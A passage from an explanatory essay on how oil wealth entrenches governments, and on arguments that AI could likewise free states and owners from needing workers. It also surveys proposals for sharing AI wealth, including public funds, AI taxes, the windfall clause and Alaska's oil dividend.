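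Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and argued that the relationship had changed around 1980. Until the 1970s, foreign companies had kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Then governments took over the companies' assets or forced them to accept new terms. By one estimate the paper cites, the governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. If oil protects dictators by funding their governments, it could not have protected them much before they controlled the money.

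The yearly rate at which countries became democratic supports this argument:

| Period | Oil income below $100 per head | Oil income above $100 per head | Oil income above $500 per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% | 1.90% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% | 0.74% |

A dictatorship with a 3.70% chance of becoming democratic each year has about a 56% chance of doing so within 22 years, compared with about 29% if the annual chance is 1.56%. Andersen and Ross also point out that one cannot tell from a country's own history what would have happened to it without oil. Oil states became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, as Haber and Menaldo had observed, but states without oil changed much more.

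The size of the effect remains uncertain. In one of Andersen and Ross's models, a large rise in oil income (about $2,600 per head) lowered a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if they dated the change to 1980, and by 4.7 points if they dated it to 1984. Even in the best-fitting version, oil accounted for about a third of 1% of the variation in democracy within countries. Oil therefore explains very little of why democracy spreads or retreats around the world, though it may matter a good deal in the countries that have a lot of it.

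*Rethinking the Resource Curse* (Smith and Waldner, 2021) raises a different objection, that particular events in the history of the Middle East and North Africa have created the appearance of a worldwide pattern. Ross's own early results give this some support, because the estimated effect of oil fell by about 40% when he allowed for lasting differences between the Middle East, sub-Saharan Africa and other regions. Of the eleven countries that Andersen and Ross identify as significant producers throughout the period since 1960, six are in the Middle East. In Latin America the pattern seems to run the other way. Daniel Treisman's *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites research by Thad Dunning showing that dictatorships there were more likely to become democratic if they had oil.

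Another possibility is that dictatorship leads to dependence on oil, perhaps because bad government ruins every other industry. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, has a reasonable answer for studies that measure oil income per head. Companies explore less in badly governed countries, so those countries should appear to have less oil than they do, which would hide a resource curse rather than create the appearance of one. This answer works less well for his original measure, oil exports as a share of national income, because poor countries use little of their own oil and so export more of it.

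### Equatorial Guinea and Norway

Equatorial Guinea, a small country in Central Africa, was already a dictatorship when companies found large offshore oil fields in the 1990s. Teodoro Obiang had overthrown his uncle in 1979 and was still president more than forty years later. In 2004, a US Senate investigation reported that Riggs Bank in Washington held more than 60 accounts for the country's government, its officials and their families, with deposits and loans approaching $700 million. Human Rights Watch (2017) found in *Manna from Heaven?* that the government had spent only 2–3% of its budget on health and education in the years for which figures existed, and around 80% on construction and other large projects. Such projects make it easy to reward a small coalition, because officials and their relatives can own the companies that win the contracts.

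Norway had been holding competitive elections for generations when Phillips Petroleum discovered the Ekofisk field in 1969. All adults had been able to vote since 1913, and the country had independent courts and a capable civil service. The state now taxes oil companies' profits at 78% and owns large stakes in the fields. It puts its net oil income into the Government Pension Fund Global, which invests only abroad. The fund was worth roughly $2 trillion at the end of 2025, or more than $350,000 for each Norwegian.

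Under a rule parliament adopted in 2001, the government may spend, on average over time, only the fund's expected return after inflation. Parliament first set the expected return at 4% a year and lowered it to 3% in 2017. On $2 trillion, 3% comes to $60 billion a year. The government can spend more than that in a recession and is supposed to spend less in good years. Unlike Alaska, which pays its residents a yearly dividend, Norway spends the money through the ordinary budget and still taxes its people heavily, so voters have the same reason to watch their government as they had before the oil.

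The rule has little legal force, since any parliamentary majority could drop it. It has lasted because the main parties support it and because voters and journalists can see how much the government withdraws from the fund. A similar fund offers much less protection where nobody can remove the ruler. Angola created one in 2012, and the following year its president put his son in charge.

Norway was also a fairly rich country before it found oil, so its wealth may have mattered as much as its institutions. Botswana, by contrast, was one of the poorest countries in the world at independence in 1966, shortly before prospectors found diamonds there. It was already holding elections and has continued to do so, although one party won every time until 2024. Botswana suggests that a country does not have to already be rich to avoid a resource curse, though two countries cannot prove that good institutions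 prevent one.

### Generous monarchies in the Gulf

Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates fit neither of these patterns. Their ruling families hold most political power, and citizens cannot replace the ruler through an election. Kuwait went furthest in sharing power, with an elected parliament that could question ministers, until the emir suspended it in 2024 for up to four years. Yet citizens of all four pay no income tax on their wages. They receive free schooling, free health care and help with housing, and they have a good chance of getting a well-paid government job.

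Some of this generosity began as a bargain. In *Oil and Politics in the Gulf* (1990), Jill Crystal describes how the merchants of Kuwait and Qatar had influence over their rulers as long as the rulers needed their money. Once oil revenue arrived, the merchants gave up much of that influence in return for a share of the wealth.

Fear of revolt also seems to play a part. When uprisings spread through the Arab world in early 2011, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion in new spending, including bonuses for state employees, half a million homes and 60,000 jobs in the interior ministry, which runs the police. In March, Saudi and Emirati forces entered Bahrain to help its monarchy deal with mass protests. The Saudi government evidently thought it useful to combine payments with force.

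Citizens have no reliable way to protect the benefits they receive. When oil prices collapsed in 2020, the Saudi government raised its sales tax from 5% to 15% and stopped a monthly allowance to state employees. No broad movement for representation followed, as Waterbury's doubts about taxation would suggest. The Gulf monarchs have kept the power to take back what they give, unlike the European elites that extended the vote.

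The benefits also reach only part of the population. In Qatar and the Emirates, roughly one resident in ten is a citizen, and foreigners do most of the work in private companies. These economies depend on foreign workers, but this gives the workers little political power because the state can deport and replace them. A government may therefore ignore workers it needs if they are easy to replace.

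### Whether oil creates dictatorship or preserves it

In his later review, Ross reports wide agreement that oil makes dictatorships last longer. He cites a statistical summary of 246 estimates from 29 studies, which found that oil had a nontrivial negative effect on democracy. Between 1960 and 2008, no dictatorship that earned more oil and gas income per person than Mexico, on average, became a lasting democracy. Researchers disagree about oil's effect on existing democracies. Some find that it makes them more stable, others find no effect, and a smaller group thinks it helps rich democracies with strong institutions but endangers weak ones.

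Morrison (2009), in *Oil, Nontax Revenue, and the Redistributional Foundations of Regime Stability*, looks at all government income that does not come from taxes, including foreign aid. He finds that more of this income is associated with greater stability in both democracies and dictatorships. Democracies use it to tax their elites less, and dictatorships use it to spend more on social programmes. Oil money can therefore benefit ordinary people in a dictatorship while making them less likely ever to govern themselves.

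A dictator also has to worry about rivals who want to replace him. Wright, Frantz and Geddes (2013) find that oil helps autocracies survive by reducing the risk that a rival autocratic group will take over. They also find that dictatorships with more oil income spend more on their armed forces, which may discourage coups. By this account, oil protects a ruler mainly against other members of the elite, so a lack of public protest would be weak evidence that he was safe.

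Further evidence comes from countries whose oil is running out. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, followed 36 countries whose oil production per head had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by about 9 points out of 100 relative to the general trend among oil producers. The rise was about 13 points in countries whose production peaked after 1980, when governments controlled more of the profits. Government revenue began to fall within about a year of the peak, while protests for democracy became more common and elections more competitive.

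Andersen and colleagues are cautious about inferring cause, because something else may have happened around the time of each peak in production. But the democracy scores had followed the general trend for the previous ten years and began to rise just as production started to fall. This makes the result stronger than a simple comparison between countries with and without oil. The oil producers remained much less democratic than other countries, so losing the income did not remove every obstacle that dictatorship had left behind.

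This research supports the view that oil mainly entrenches the government already in place. Obiang and the Gulf's royal families ruled before the oil came, and Norway was already a democracy. There is less evidence that oil turns working democracies into dictatorships. But entrenchment can make a bad government worse. Ross's review finds that oil increases some kinds of corruption and helps cause civil conflict in low- and middle-income countries. It also cites studies in which dictators with more oil allowed less press freedom. Norwegians have shared in their country's oil wealth largely because they could already vote out a government that kept it from them.

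## The argument that AI will free the powerful from needing workers

Oil can pay a government's bills, but people still have to run its ministries and serve in its army. Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that AI could take over that work and most other jobs. States and companies that get their income from AI would then have little reason to look after ordinary people.

### The intelligence curse

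The argument begins with the claim that AI will replace most human labour. Drago and Laine imagine a system in 2030 that does a junior analyst's work faster and better for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the analyst costs. Most companies would first hire fewer junior staff, then wait for a recession or a bad quarter to announce layoffs, and do the same with more senior staff as the systems improved. A company that kept its staff would lose business to cheaper rivals. Drago and Laine accept that regulation, unions and sceptical managers could slow this, and they expect much manual work to last longer because robots lag behind software.

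They also claim that the income from this work will go to the owners of AI and other capital. At present, even a rich investor has to find talented people, who are rare, hard to judge and often unwilling to work for whoever pays the most. If AI can do their work, the investor can buy more copies of the best system instead. People without capital then lose their main source of bargaining power.

Governments and companies would therefore earn less by investing in people. Suppose a state spends $100 on a girl's schooling, which later adds $400 to what she produces. If the state takes 30% of output in tax, it gets back $120 and gains $20, ignoring the delay. If AI does much of the work she trained for and her schooling adds only $100, the state gets back $30 and loses $70. By McGuire and Olson's rule, a state with a 30% share breaks even when a dollar of schooling adds $3.33 to output. Schooling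 that returned $2 per dollar would still benefit society, but a state that cared only about revenue would not pay for it.

The same reasoning applies to pay and political rights. Technology companies offer engineers high salaries and free meals because rivals would otherwise hire them. States that depend on skilled workers and inventors have reason to give them reliable courts and some freedom of speech. Drago and Laine call the loss of these incentives the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse. They expect it to be stronger than the resource curse because AI keeps improving and does not run out. Countries tended to become more democratic after their oil production peaked, but a state that relies on AI might never face such a decline.

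The evidence from oil states supports only part of this argument, since oil seems mainly to entrench whatever government is already in power. Drago and Laine acknowledge Norway's success and think democracy is probably necessary to escape the curse, but they regard neglect as the default outcome. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) describes a similar collapse of democratic institutions as a tail risk, an unlikely but very damaging outcome.

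### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power without anyone planning it. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well today because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because none of them can function without people. The importance of the second reason is easy to overlook, since these systems have always needed people.

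Companies would hand more and more decisions to AI because those that kept humans in charge would be slower and more expensive. As wages fell, people would have less influence as consumers, whose spending makes up about 70% of the US economy. Production could shift towards data centres and other things that AI-run businesses need.

Culture would change in a similar way. In the past, an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. If AI systems can create and spread ideas among themselves, a harmful ideology can survive without a healthy human community. In government, politicians might still win elections but rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Eventually neither they nor the voters would understand the decisions well enough to challenge them.

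Using one of these systems to correct another may not help. For example, if a state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would have money to spend, but they would rely on a state that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues say this would only move the problem from the economy to politics.

They think people could lose influence while still living comfortably. In a worse case, AI-run businesses would bid up the price of land, energy and raw materials until people could not afford necessities, even as the economy grew.

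Drago and Laine mostly describe a shifted harm, in which the owners of AI gain at other people's expense. Gradual disempowerment could become a shared harm, because owners and rulers might also lose control to systems they no longer understand. Even selfish leaders would then have a reason to prevent it, but they would face a collective action problem, because any company or country that kept humans in charge would fall behind those that didn't. Drago and Laine's account overlaps with this one, since they also discuss competitive pressure and mention extinction as the worst case.

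Kulveit and colleagues rely mainly on plausible mechanisms and historical comparisons, so it is hard to tell how fast or how far these changes would go. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stopped improving while companies and governments still needed people for important work, people would keep some of their influence.

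### Wages and the labour share in economic models

In *We Won't Be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can do all economically valuable work given enough computing power. He calls work that is essential to growth, such as energy production and logistics, "bottleneck" work. He assumes that computing power grows without limit but the human workforce does not, so any bottleneck work that only people could do would eventually hold back growth. In his model, AI ends up doing some of every kind of bottleneck work, while people may keep some "accessory" work, such as fine dining or the arts, that does not need to expand with the economy.

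People still earn wages because their work saves computing power that the economy can use elsewhere. In the simplest version of the model, output is proportional to Q + H, where Q is the available computing power and H is the amount needed to replace all human work. If H and Q are both 100, workers receive half of all income. If Q grows to 9,900, they receive 1%, although their wages have not changed. As computing power grows, the labour share, the part of national income paid for work, approaches zero without anyone becoming poorer.

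Restrepo finds that total wages would be higher than before AGI. He reasons that if workers could earn more without AGI, some of them could form a separate economy that did not use it. He notes that this reasoning fails if both economies need the same limited resource, such as land. It also applies only to total wages, so some workers could still lose heavily. Drago and Laine cite the researcher Matthew Barnett, who thinks competition for land and other fixed inputs could push wages down, and guesses there is a one in three chance of wages falling below subsistence level before 2045.

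The labour share may take a long time to approach zero. Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations per second and that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. By these figures, the computers match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. Their capacity would have to double 16 to 23 times to match eight billion brains. This comparison is very rough, since AI may need much less computing power than a brain for many kinds of work.

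A falling labour share also does not by itself make schooling unprofitable for the state, because the state's return depends on how much schooling adds to output. If schooling still adds $400, the state still gains $20 per pupil, however much it earns from AI. But that gain would become a tiny part of the state's budget, and the state would lose little if people went on strike. Restrepo writes that nobody would notice if half the population stopped working.

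Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, study an earlier stage, in which AI can replace only some workers. They divide people into three groups: those whose work AI can do, such as translators; those who help build AI but could also work elsewhere, such as engineers; and those whose work AI can't do and who don't help build it, such as nurses. The table below shows what their equations give for a competitive economy in which the three groups are the same size and only the engineers can build AI. All values start at 100.

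| AI productivity | Total output | Replaceable workers' wage | AI builders' wage | Other workers' wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (companies begin to use AI) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 104 | 69 | 139 | 104 |
| 4 | 116 | 46 | 186 | 116 |

In this example, the economy grows by 16%, but replaceable workers lose more than half their wages because they can charge no more than the AI that competes with them. AI builders gain because other employers have to outbid the AI industry for them. Education that turns a replaceable worker into an AI builder adds nothing to output at first, but adds 140 a year once AI is four times as productive. AI can therefore raise the return on some kinds of schooling as long as there is valuable work it cannot do. Retraining lets more people earn the higher wage, but it does not narrow the wage gap in this model because having more AI builders also makes AI cheaper.

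Competition among AI companies might spread the gains by lowering prices. Jackson and Kanik find that a monopolist would sell less AI at a higher price than competing companies would. The wages of replaceable workers would fall less under a monopoly, but the economy would produce less. Competition leaves more to share, but replaceable workers benefit only if the state transfers some of the gains to them. At first, even taxing away the monopolist's entire profit would not cover those workers' losses. In one simulation, the profit covers them only when AI is almost six times as productive as when companies began to use it.

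Competition also does not change who owns the computers. In Restrepo's model, the economy is fully competitive, yet almost all income eventually goes to the owners of computing power, so ordinary people would need to own some of it to share in that income. Jackson and Kanik's competitive model cannot be used to test whether owners of capital would receive nearly all income, because it includes no such owners and all income goes to workers.

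### Jobs and wages so far

Kulveit and colleagues write that the US labour share has stayed around 60% for more than a century. A narrower Bureau of Labor Statistics measure, which covers nonfarm businesses, fell from above 60% in 2000 to 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since 1947. Much of that fall came before 2015, when companies did not yet have AI that could write or program well, so AI cannot have caused most of the decline, though it may add to it.

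Payroll records give more direct evidence of AI's effect on jobs. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported a 13% relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI. In an August 2026 update, they put the gap between these workers and their peers at 19% but found no widespread displacement. This fits Drago and Laine's prediction that companies would cut junior hiring first, though a general hiring slump at technology companies could have had a similar effect.

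It is also uncertain which workers AI will affect next. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, finds that models of which occupations are vulnerable to AI differ widely in their forecasts. So far, the data show that some young workers may be losing ground, but companies and states still depend heavily on human work.

### Votes, customers and generosity

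A government that answers to voters may pay for schooling even if it loses money by doing so. When $100 of schooling adds $200 to output, the treasury gets back only $60 in taxes, but voters as a whole gain $100. The treatment of retired people is some evidence that voting can protect those who no longer work. They produce relatively little that a state can tax, yet democracies spend heavily on their pensions and health care.

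Retired people have allies, however, because workers expect to grow old themselves. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that once governments no longer needed people's taxes or cooperation, they would have less to lose by taking away people's rights. Companies made rich by AI could use their money to influence elections and public opinion. The vote still seems to be the best protection in countries where democracy is well established, but all of those countries have also depended on their people's work. Norway has oil, but it also taxes its people heavily and drafts some of them into its army, so it is not a test of whether the vote would be enough on its own.

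Companies also need customers, so some owners might want to support people's incomes. *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2025) models a country in which the owners of companies control policy and workers buy goods in order of need. If each good costs 50 cents to make with AI and sells for $1, a worker who earns $10 buys the first ten goods. The maker of the twelfth good sells nothing to workers, so it wants to tax all profits at one third and give the money to them, which would raise each worker's budget to $12. The maker of the fifth good already sells to every worker, so it wants no tax.

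Together, the owners make $5 in profit per worker without the tax but keep only $4 with it, because some of the money they give away pays for making the extra goods. Saint-Paul finds that if owners compete to influence politicians, the makers of necessities can outbid the makers of luxuries and prevent any redistribution. Some luxury producers might instead support limits on AI to preserve a middle class that can afford their products, especially if the state cannot collect enough tax to pay for a large basic income.

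*The Intelligence Curse* also argues against relying on companies' need for customers, because companies could trade with one another and with governments. They could produce energy, chips and robots for whatever their owners want, including colonising Mars. Businesses such as cafés would fail when people lost their incomes, but the owners of land and power stations could become richer than ever.

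Owners might support people simply because it would cost them little if output grew enough. The United States has about 340 million people and produces about $30 trillion a year. Giving everyone $50,000 a year would cost $17 trillion, which is more than half of current output but less than 6% of output ten times as large. A few very generous owners might be able to pay for it themselves.

People often fail to give even when they can easily afford it. Most rich countries spend well under 1% of their national income on aid to far poorer countries. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine concede that abundance would soften the effects of inequality, but point out that neither greed nor competition between states has a natural stopping point. A country that taxed its AI companies to support its people might fear falling behind one that did not. Even if AI owners gave freely, they could later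 stop, so people would have no secure claim to their income.

### Old institutions and work that needs people

Drago and Laine accept that institutions can long outlast the conditions that produced them, and they credit moral ideas and growing wealth with some of the improvement in how states treat people. But they think material incentives prevail in the long run. Drawing on the historian Ian Morris, they point out that almost all farming societies became hierarchical and patriarchal, while industrial states gained from having educated and relatively free citizens.

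They also cite *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), by MacInnes and colleagues, who argue that competition forces states to adopt whatever social structure new technology makes strongest. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could fight with it, so power became more centralised. Power spread out again with iron, which was plentiful enough to arm large numbers of ordinary men.

These examples cover such long periods that they offer little evidence about the next few decades. Courts, parliaments and welfare states might survive for generations after people lost their economic importance, which would give voters time to adapt them. But AI could change the economy much faster than iron or the plough did. How well institutions survive may therefore depend on how quickly people lose their economic importance.

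People may also remain valuable because others prefer human contact, as parents may when choosing a teacher for their children. Drago and Laine reply that this preference does not help if nobody has a reason to fund the school. This is a good answer for public services and for businesses whose customers have lost their incomes, but not for people who work directly for the rich.

Restrepo doubts that a preference for human contact would keep wages growing. He suggests that a sufficiently capable AI therapist, always available and familiar with every detail of a patient's life, might make up for not being human. Even if such a system were too expensive to use, its cost would limit what human therapists could charge. This conclusion depends on his assumption that AI can replace every kind of work at some finite cost. If even one bottleneck still required people, those workers' pay would rise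 along with the economy, and they could stop production by going on strike, much as dockworkers can today, which gives them some of their bargaining power.

### Automated police and armies

People whose work is not needed may still be dangerous to ignore, because they can revolt. *The Intelligence Curse* cites research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog finding that threats of revolt led most of the Gulf monarchies to build welfare states, despite little economic benefit to the rulers. If AI took over production but soldiers and police remained human, rulers would still have a reason to fund welfare to prevent revolt.

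A human army also limits what a ruler can do. Kulveit and colleagues note that a government risks a coup if it mistreats its soldiers, or the people they come from, too badly, and that soldiers can refuse orders. In Petrograd in 1917, troops who had fired on crowds mutinied and joined the revolution, and the tsar abdicated within days. Some governments have reduced this risk by hiring foreigners, as Bahrain has done for its police, and replacing people with machines could reduce it much further.

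Automation could weaken revolt. AI surveillance could detect and break up a movement before it grew, and armed robots could fight people whom human soldiers might refuse to shoot. Surveillance will probably come first because it needs software and cameras but few robots. It would make revolt harder to organise even if every soldier were still human.

In the earlier example based on Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a poor family valued a successful revolution at $400, far more than the elite's occasional payments were worth. Suppose automated policing reduces the chance of success to one in ten, and the family loses nothing if a revolt fails. Attempting a revolution is then worth only $40 to the family, and the elite can prevent it by paying them about $14 in each dangerous year, less than half of what it offered before. If revolt became impossible, a selfish elite would have no reason to pay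 anything.

Some new weapons could help rebels instead. Cheap drones have made it easier for small forces to damage much larger ones. Drago and Laine do not rule out that a revolutionary movement could use them to defeat an existing army. But they expect the most powerful countries to control the most capable AI, so they think revolt is less likely to protect people than it was in the past.

A ruler with an automated army would still have to worry about the people who control it. Fewer people would have to support a coup, but software permissions could make the weapons harder to misuse. Drago and Laine are unsure whether coups would become easier or harder. Oil already seems to protect dictators mainly against rivals within the elite. An automated army might make those rivals the only people a dictator had to fear, but replacing one member of the elite with another would do little for everyone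 else.

In a democracy, elected officials and courts could require automated weapons to refuse unlawful orders and could divide control of them among several institutions. These safeguards would depend on who could change the software and whether anyone else would notice. Automated policing could therefore leave some checks on a government in place, but it would remove human officers' ability to refuse orders, which has restrained governments even where people had no vote and no fair courts.

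For now, governments still need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the use of AI, argues that governments should pass the tax before they lose all incentive to do so. The paper exaggerates the comparison with oil states by wrongly claiming that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but its advice about timing does not depend on that claim. People can demand more while governments still need them, though a later government that no longer needed them could repeal the tax.

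## Plans to share AI wealth

Some of the people who would have to pay for sharing AI wealth have proposed ways to do it. In April, for example, ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, published *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), which suggests that the US government rely less on taxing wages and more on taxing corporate profits, capital gains and automated work. It also suggests a national wealth fund, partly financed by AI companies, that would give every citizen a share of the returns. OpenAI calls these ideas early and exploratory, and does not say how much the companies would contribute. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the paper as a starting point, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026).

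### Taxes, funds and accounts

An American employer pays payroll tax of 7.65% on most wages, or $4,590 a year on a salary of $60,000. If software replaces the worker, the government loses that money along with the worker's own taxes. A tax on automated work could make up the loss, but officials would have to decide what counts as automation, and nobody knows, for example, how many clerks a spreadsheet replaces. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) compare many such taxes in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. They conclude that policies that share out the income from capital, including computers and robots, are the most likely to reduce inequality permanently.

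Gardels's *The Next US Presidential Election Will Be About AI* describes Altman's plan to share AI wealth through a 2.5% tax on companies above a certain market value, which they could pay in shares. Altman's 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything* proposed collecting such a tax every year, together with a tax on land. The company tax would cover large companies of every kind, including banks and supermarkets, so the owners of AI companies would bear only part of the cost.

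Senator Bernie Sanders wants AI companies to hand over half of their stock in a one-time tax. The stock would go into a public fund that would pay cash to Americans and help finance health care, education and housing. The fund would also vote its shares and have equal representation on each company's board, so the public would gain some control as well as income. Gardels reports that Altman asked to meet Sanders and told him he agreed with the general idea but thought 50% was too extreme.

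Sanders has also long wanted workers to own part of the companies that employ them. As a presidential candidate in 2019, he proposed that large companies give employees at least 20% of their stock over time and let them elect 45% of the directors. The plan would do little for people who had already lost their jobs to AI. If a company replaced nine tenths of its staff, the remaining tenth would share the whole 20%.

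Other politicians and companies support some kind of public stake. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has called for a national fund with holdings in AI. President Trump said there was "something very interesting" about public ownership of AI shares. Senator Ted Cruz supports a fund but opposes direct government ownership of AI companies, and some Republicans want any transfer of shares to be voluntary. Their positions differ widely, though, on the sums involved and how much control the public would have.

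California's governor, Gavin Newsom, prefers what he calls universal basic capital, which SiliconANGLE (2026) describes as giving every resident a stake in assets such as stocks, bonds and wealth funds. "We don't need charity. We need ownership," Newsom said in a speech quoted by NCEO, a centre for employee ownership. Two days later, on 21 May 2026, he signed an executive order on AI and jobs. According to the California Governor's Office (2026), the order tells the state to explore universal basic capital, along with severance standards, employment insurance and worker ownership. The order does not itself give anyone capital, and Miller (2026), in *California's Executive Order on AI*, reports that agencies had 180 days to make recommendations.

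### The cost of a national dividend

Altman helped fund a study in which 1,000 low-income Americans received $1,000 a month for three years. Paying the same $12,000 a year to all of the roughly 260 million US adults would cost $3.1 trillion a year. Total federal revenue was about $5.2 trillion in fiscal year 2025.

A public fund that paid out 4% of its value each year would need $78 trillion, or $300,000 per adult, to cover this. At 3%, the rate Norway now uses for its oil fund, it would need $104 trillion. All the companies on the US stock market were worth roughly $70 trillion at the end of 2025. Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. The $78 trillion fund would be about 56 times that size.

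The table below shows what smaller funds could pay. It assumes that the companies Sanders would tax are together worth $4 trillion, that Altman's tax applies to the whole stock market, and that share prices stay the same.

| Fund's holdings | Value | Payout at 4% | Yearly payment per adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of OpenAI | $1.4 trillion | $56 billion | $215 |
| Half of the AI companies (Sanders) | $2 trillion | $80 billion | $308 |
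| 2.5% of all listed companies, taken once | $1.75 trillion | $70 billion | $269 |
| 2.5% a year from private owners, for ten years | $15.7 trillion | $626 billion | $2,410 |
| The fund needed for $12,000 | $78 trillion | $3.1 trillion | $12,000 |

A government could pay more at first by handing out each year's tax revenue instead of saving it. A 2.5% tax on $70 trillion would give each adult about $6,700 in the first year, though shareholders would have to pay the tax indefinitely. This is closer to Altman's 2021 plan, which he estimated could pay $13,500 a year within a decade if companies and land doubled in value.

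AI could also make the companies Sanders wants to tax far more valuable. His half would be enough for the full $12,000 if they were worth $156 trillion. More modest growth would pay for much less. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, examine a scenario in which AI adds half a percentage point a year to productivity growth in most of the economy. After two decades, US output is about 10% higher than it would otherwise have been. A dividend of $3.1 trillion is about a tenth of current output, so if it grew with the economy, it would use up the entire gain.

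In the most extreme scenario that Dynan and colleagues consider, productivity growth rises by a percentage point a year, the number of workers falls by 6%, and all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of the population. The government could then tax little of the new income through wages. Dynan and colleagues treat their scenarios as illustrations and do not estimate how likely they are.

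People outside the United States would get nothing from an American dividend. Their governments could tax AI services sold in their countries, but much of the profit might go to owners abroad.

### The windfall clause

In *The Windfall Clause*, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues (2020) proposed a way that AI profits could benefit people everywhere. An AI company would sign a binding promise to give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous compared with world output. The share would rise in brackets, as in an income tax. The example below uses one of the paper's illustrative schedules and assumes a world output of $120 trillion and a company that earns $2 trillion in a year.

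| Company's profit as a share of world output | Profit in this bracket | Share given away | Company's payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | First $120 billion | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | Next $1.08 trillion | 1% | $10.8 billion |
| 1% to 10% | Remaining $800 billion | 20% | $160 billion |
| Above 10% | None | 50% | $0 |

The company pays $170.8 billion, or about 8.5% of its profit. A company that earned $100 billion would pay nothing. One company would have to earn about $13.9 trillion a year, nearly half of current US output, for its payments to cover the $3.1 trillion American dividend.

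Signing early costs a company little because it will probably never earn that much. If it has a one-in-a-hundred chance of earning $2 trillion in a given year, its expected payment for that year is only $1.7 billion. In return, it might win goodwill from governments and attract employees who care about how it uses its wealth. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a company could cite these benefits to its shareholders to justify the promise under US company law.

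The promise would matter most once a company was rich enough to owe hundreds of billions of dollars, but it would also be hardest to enforce then. The company could move profits into other firms, spend them on expansion or lobby for a change in the law. Signing while courts can still enforce the contract would help, but would not guarantee that they could enforce it later. No leading AI company appears to have adopted the clause.

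### Founders' and employees' pledges

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2026 that all seven of its co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. If each had a stake worth $7 billion, their gifts would total about $39 billion. That would be a huge sum for charities, but split among all American adults it would amount to a one-time payment of only about $150 each.

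Amodei also wrote that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars and that Anthropic had promised to match their gifts. In early job advertisements, Anthropic offered to give three shares for every share an employee donated, for up to half of the employee's grant. In later ones, it offered to give one share for every share donated, for up to a quarter of the grant. A company's promise to match gifts may be enforceable as part of an employment contract, while a founder's public statement usually is not.

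Altman signed the Giving Pledge in 2024. Its signatories promise to give most of their wealth to charity during their lives or in their wills, but the promise has no legal force. The Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning research group, reported in 2025 that 8 of 22 deceased American signatories had given away at least half of their wealth. Some of the others may have intended to but put it off too long.

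A donor can make a gift irrevocable by transferring shares to a charitable foundation or a donor-advised fund, an account whose money can go only to charity. But the donor usually influences who receives the money and when. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, which received about a quarter of the company when it restructured in 2025, also chooses its own causes. Such gifts may do a great deal of good without giving people who lose their wages any right to an income.

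### Alaska's oil dividend

Alaska has tested how durable a right to income from a public fund is. Since 1976, its constitution has required the state to put at least a quarter of its oil royalties into the Alaska Permanent Fund and forbidden it to spend the principal. Since 1982, the state has paid a yearly dividend to nearly every resident, including children. An ordinary law sets the total payout at 52.5% of the fund's average yearly income over five years.

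Many Alaskans thought their politicians had wasted the $900 million that the state received for oil leases in 1969. Governor Jay Hammond wanted the state's oil fund to pay residents a dividend, partly because this would give them a reason to protect the fund. He seems to have been right, since about 83% of voters rejected a 1999 plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on government services.

But in 2016, after oil prices had collapsed and left the state with a large deficit, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend. Each resident received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. A state senator and two former legislators sued. The following year, the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that the formula did not guarantee payment, because legislators had to approve the money each year and the governor could veto it.

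Voters still cared about the dividend. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising to pay it in full, but the legislature did not return to the formula. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, the same as the first one in 1982, although prices had more than tripled since then.

Walker answered to voters and needed money for public services in a state without an income tax, so the dividend could shrink without anyone being greedy. The constitution protected the fund's principal throughout, but only an ordinary law protected the dividend. A national AI dividend could have the same weakness, and its recipients might have less economic influence to defend it.

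Gardels thinks people should own the assets in individual accounts, partly so that the government doesn't hold them. A later government might find it harder to seize private accounts than to reduce a yearly payment. But people who own shares can also sell them. In the early 1990s, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, and many sold them cheaply to buyers who later controlled those companies. A ban on selling would prevent this, but politicians would still control the rules. Small, scattered accounts would also give people less say over an AI company than Sanders's fund, which would vote as one large shareholder.

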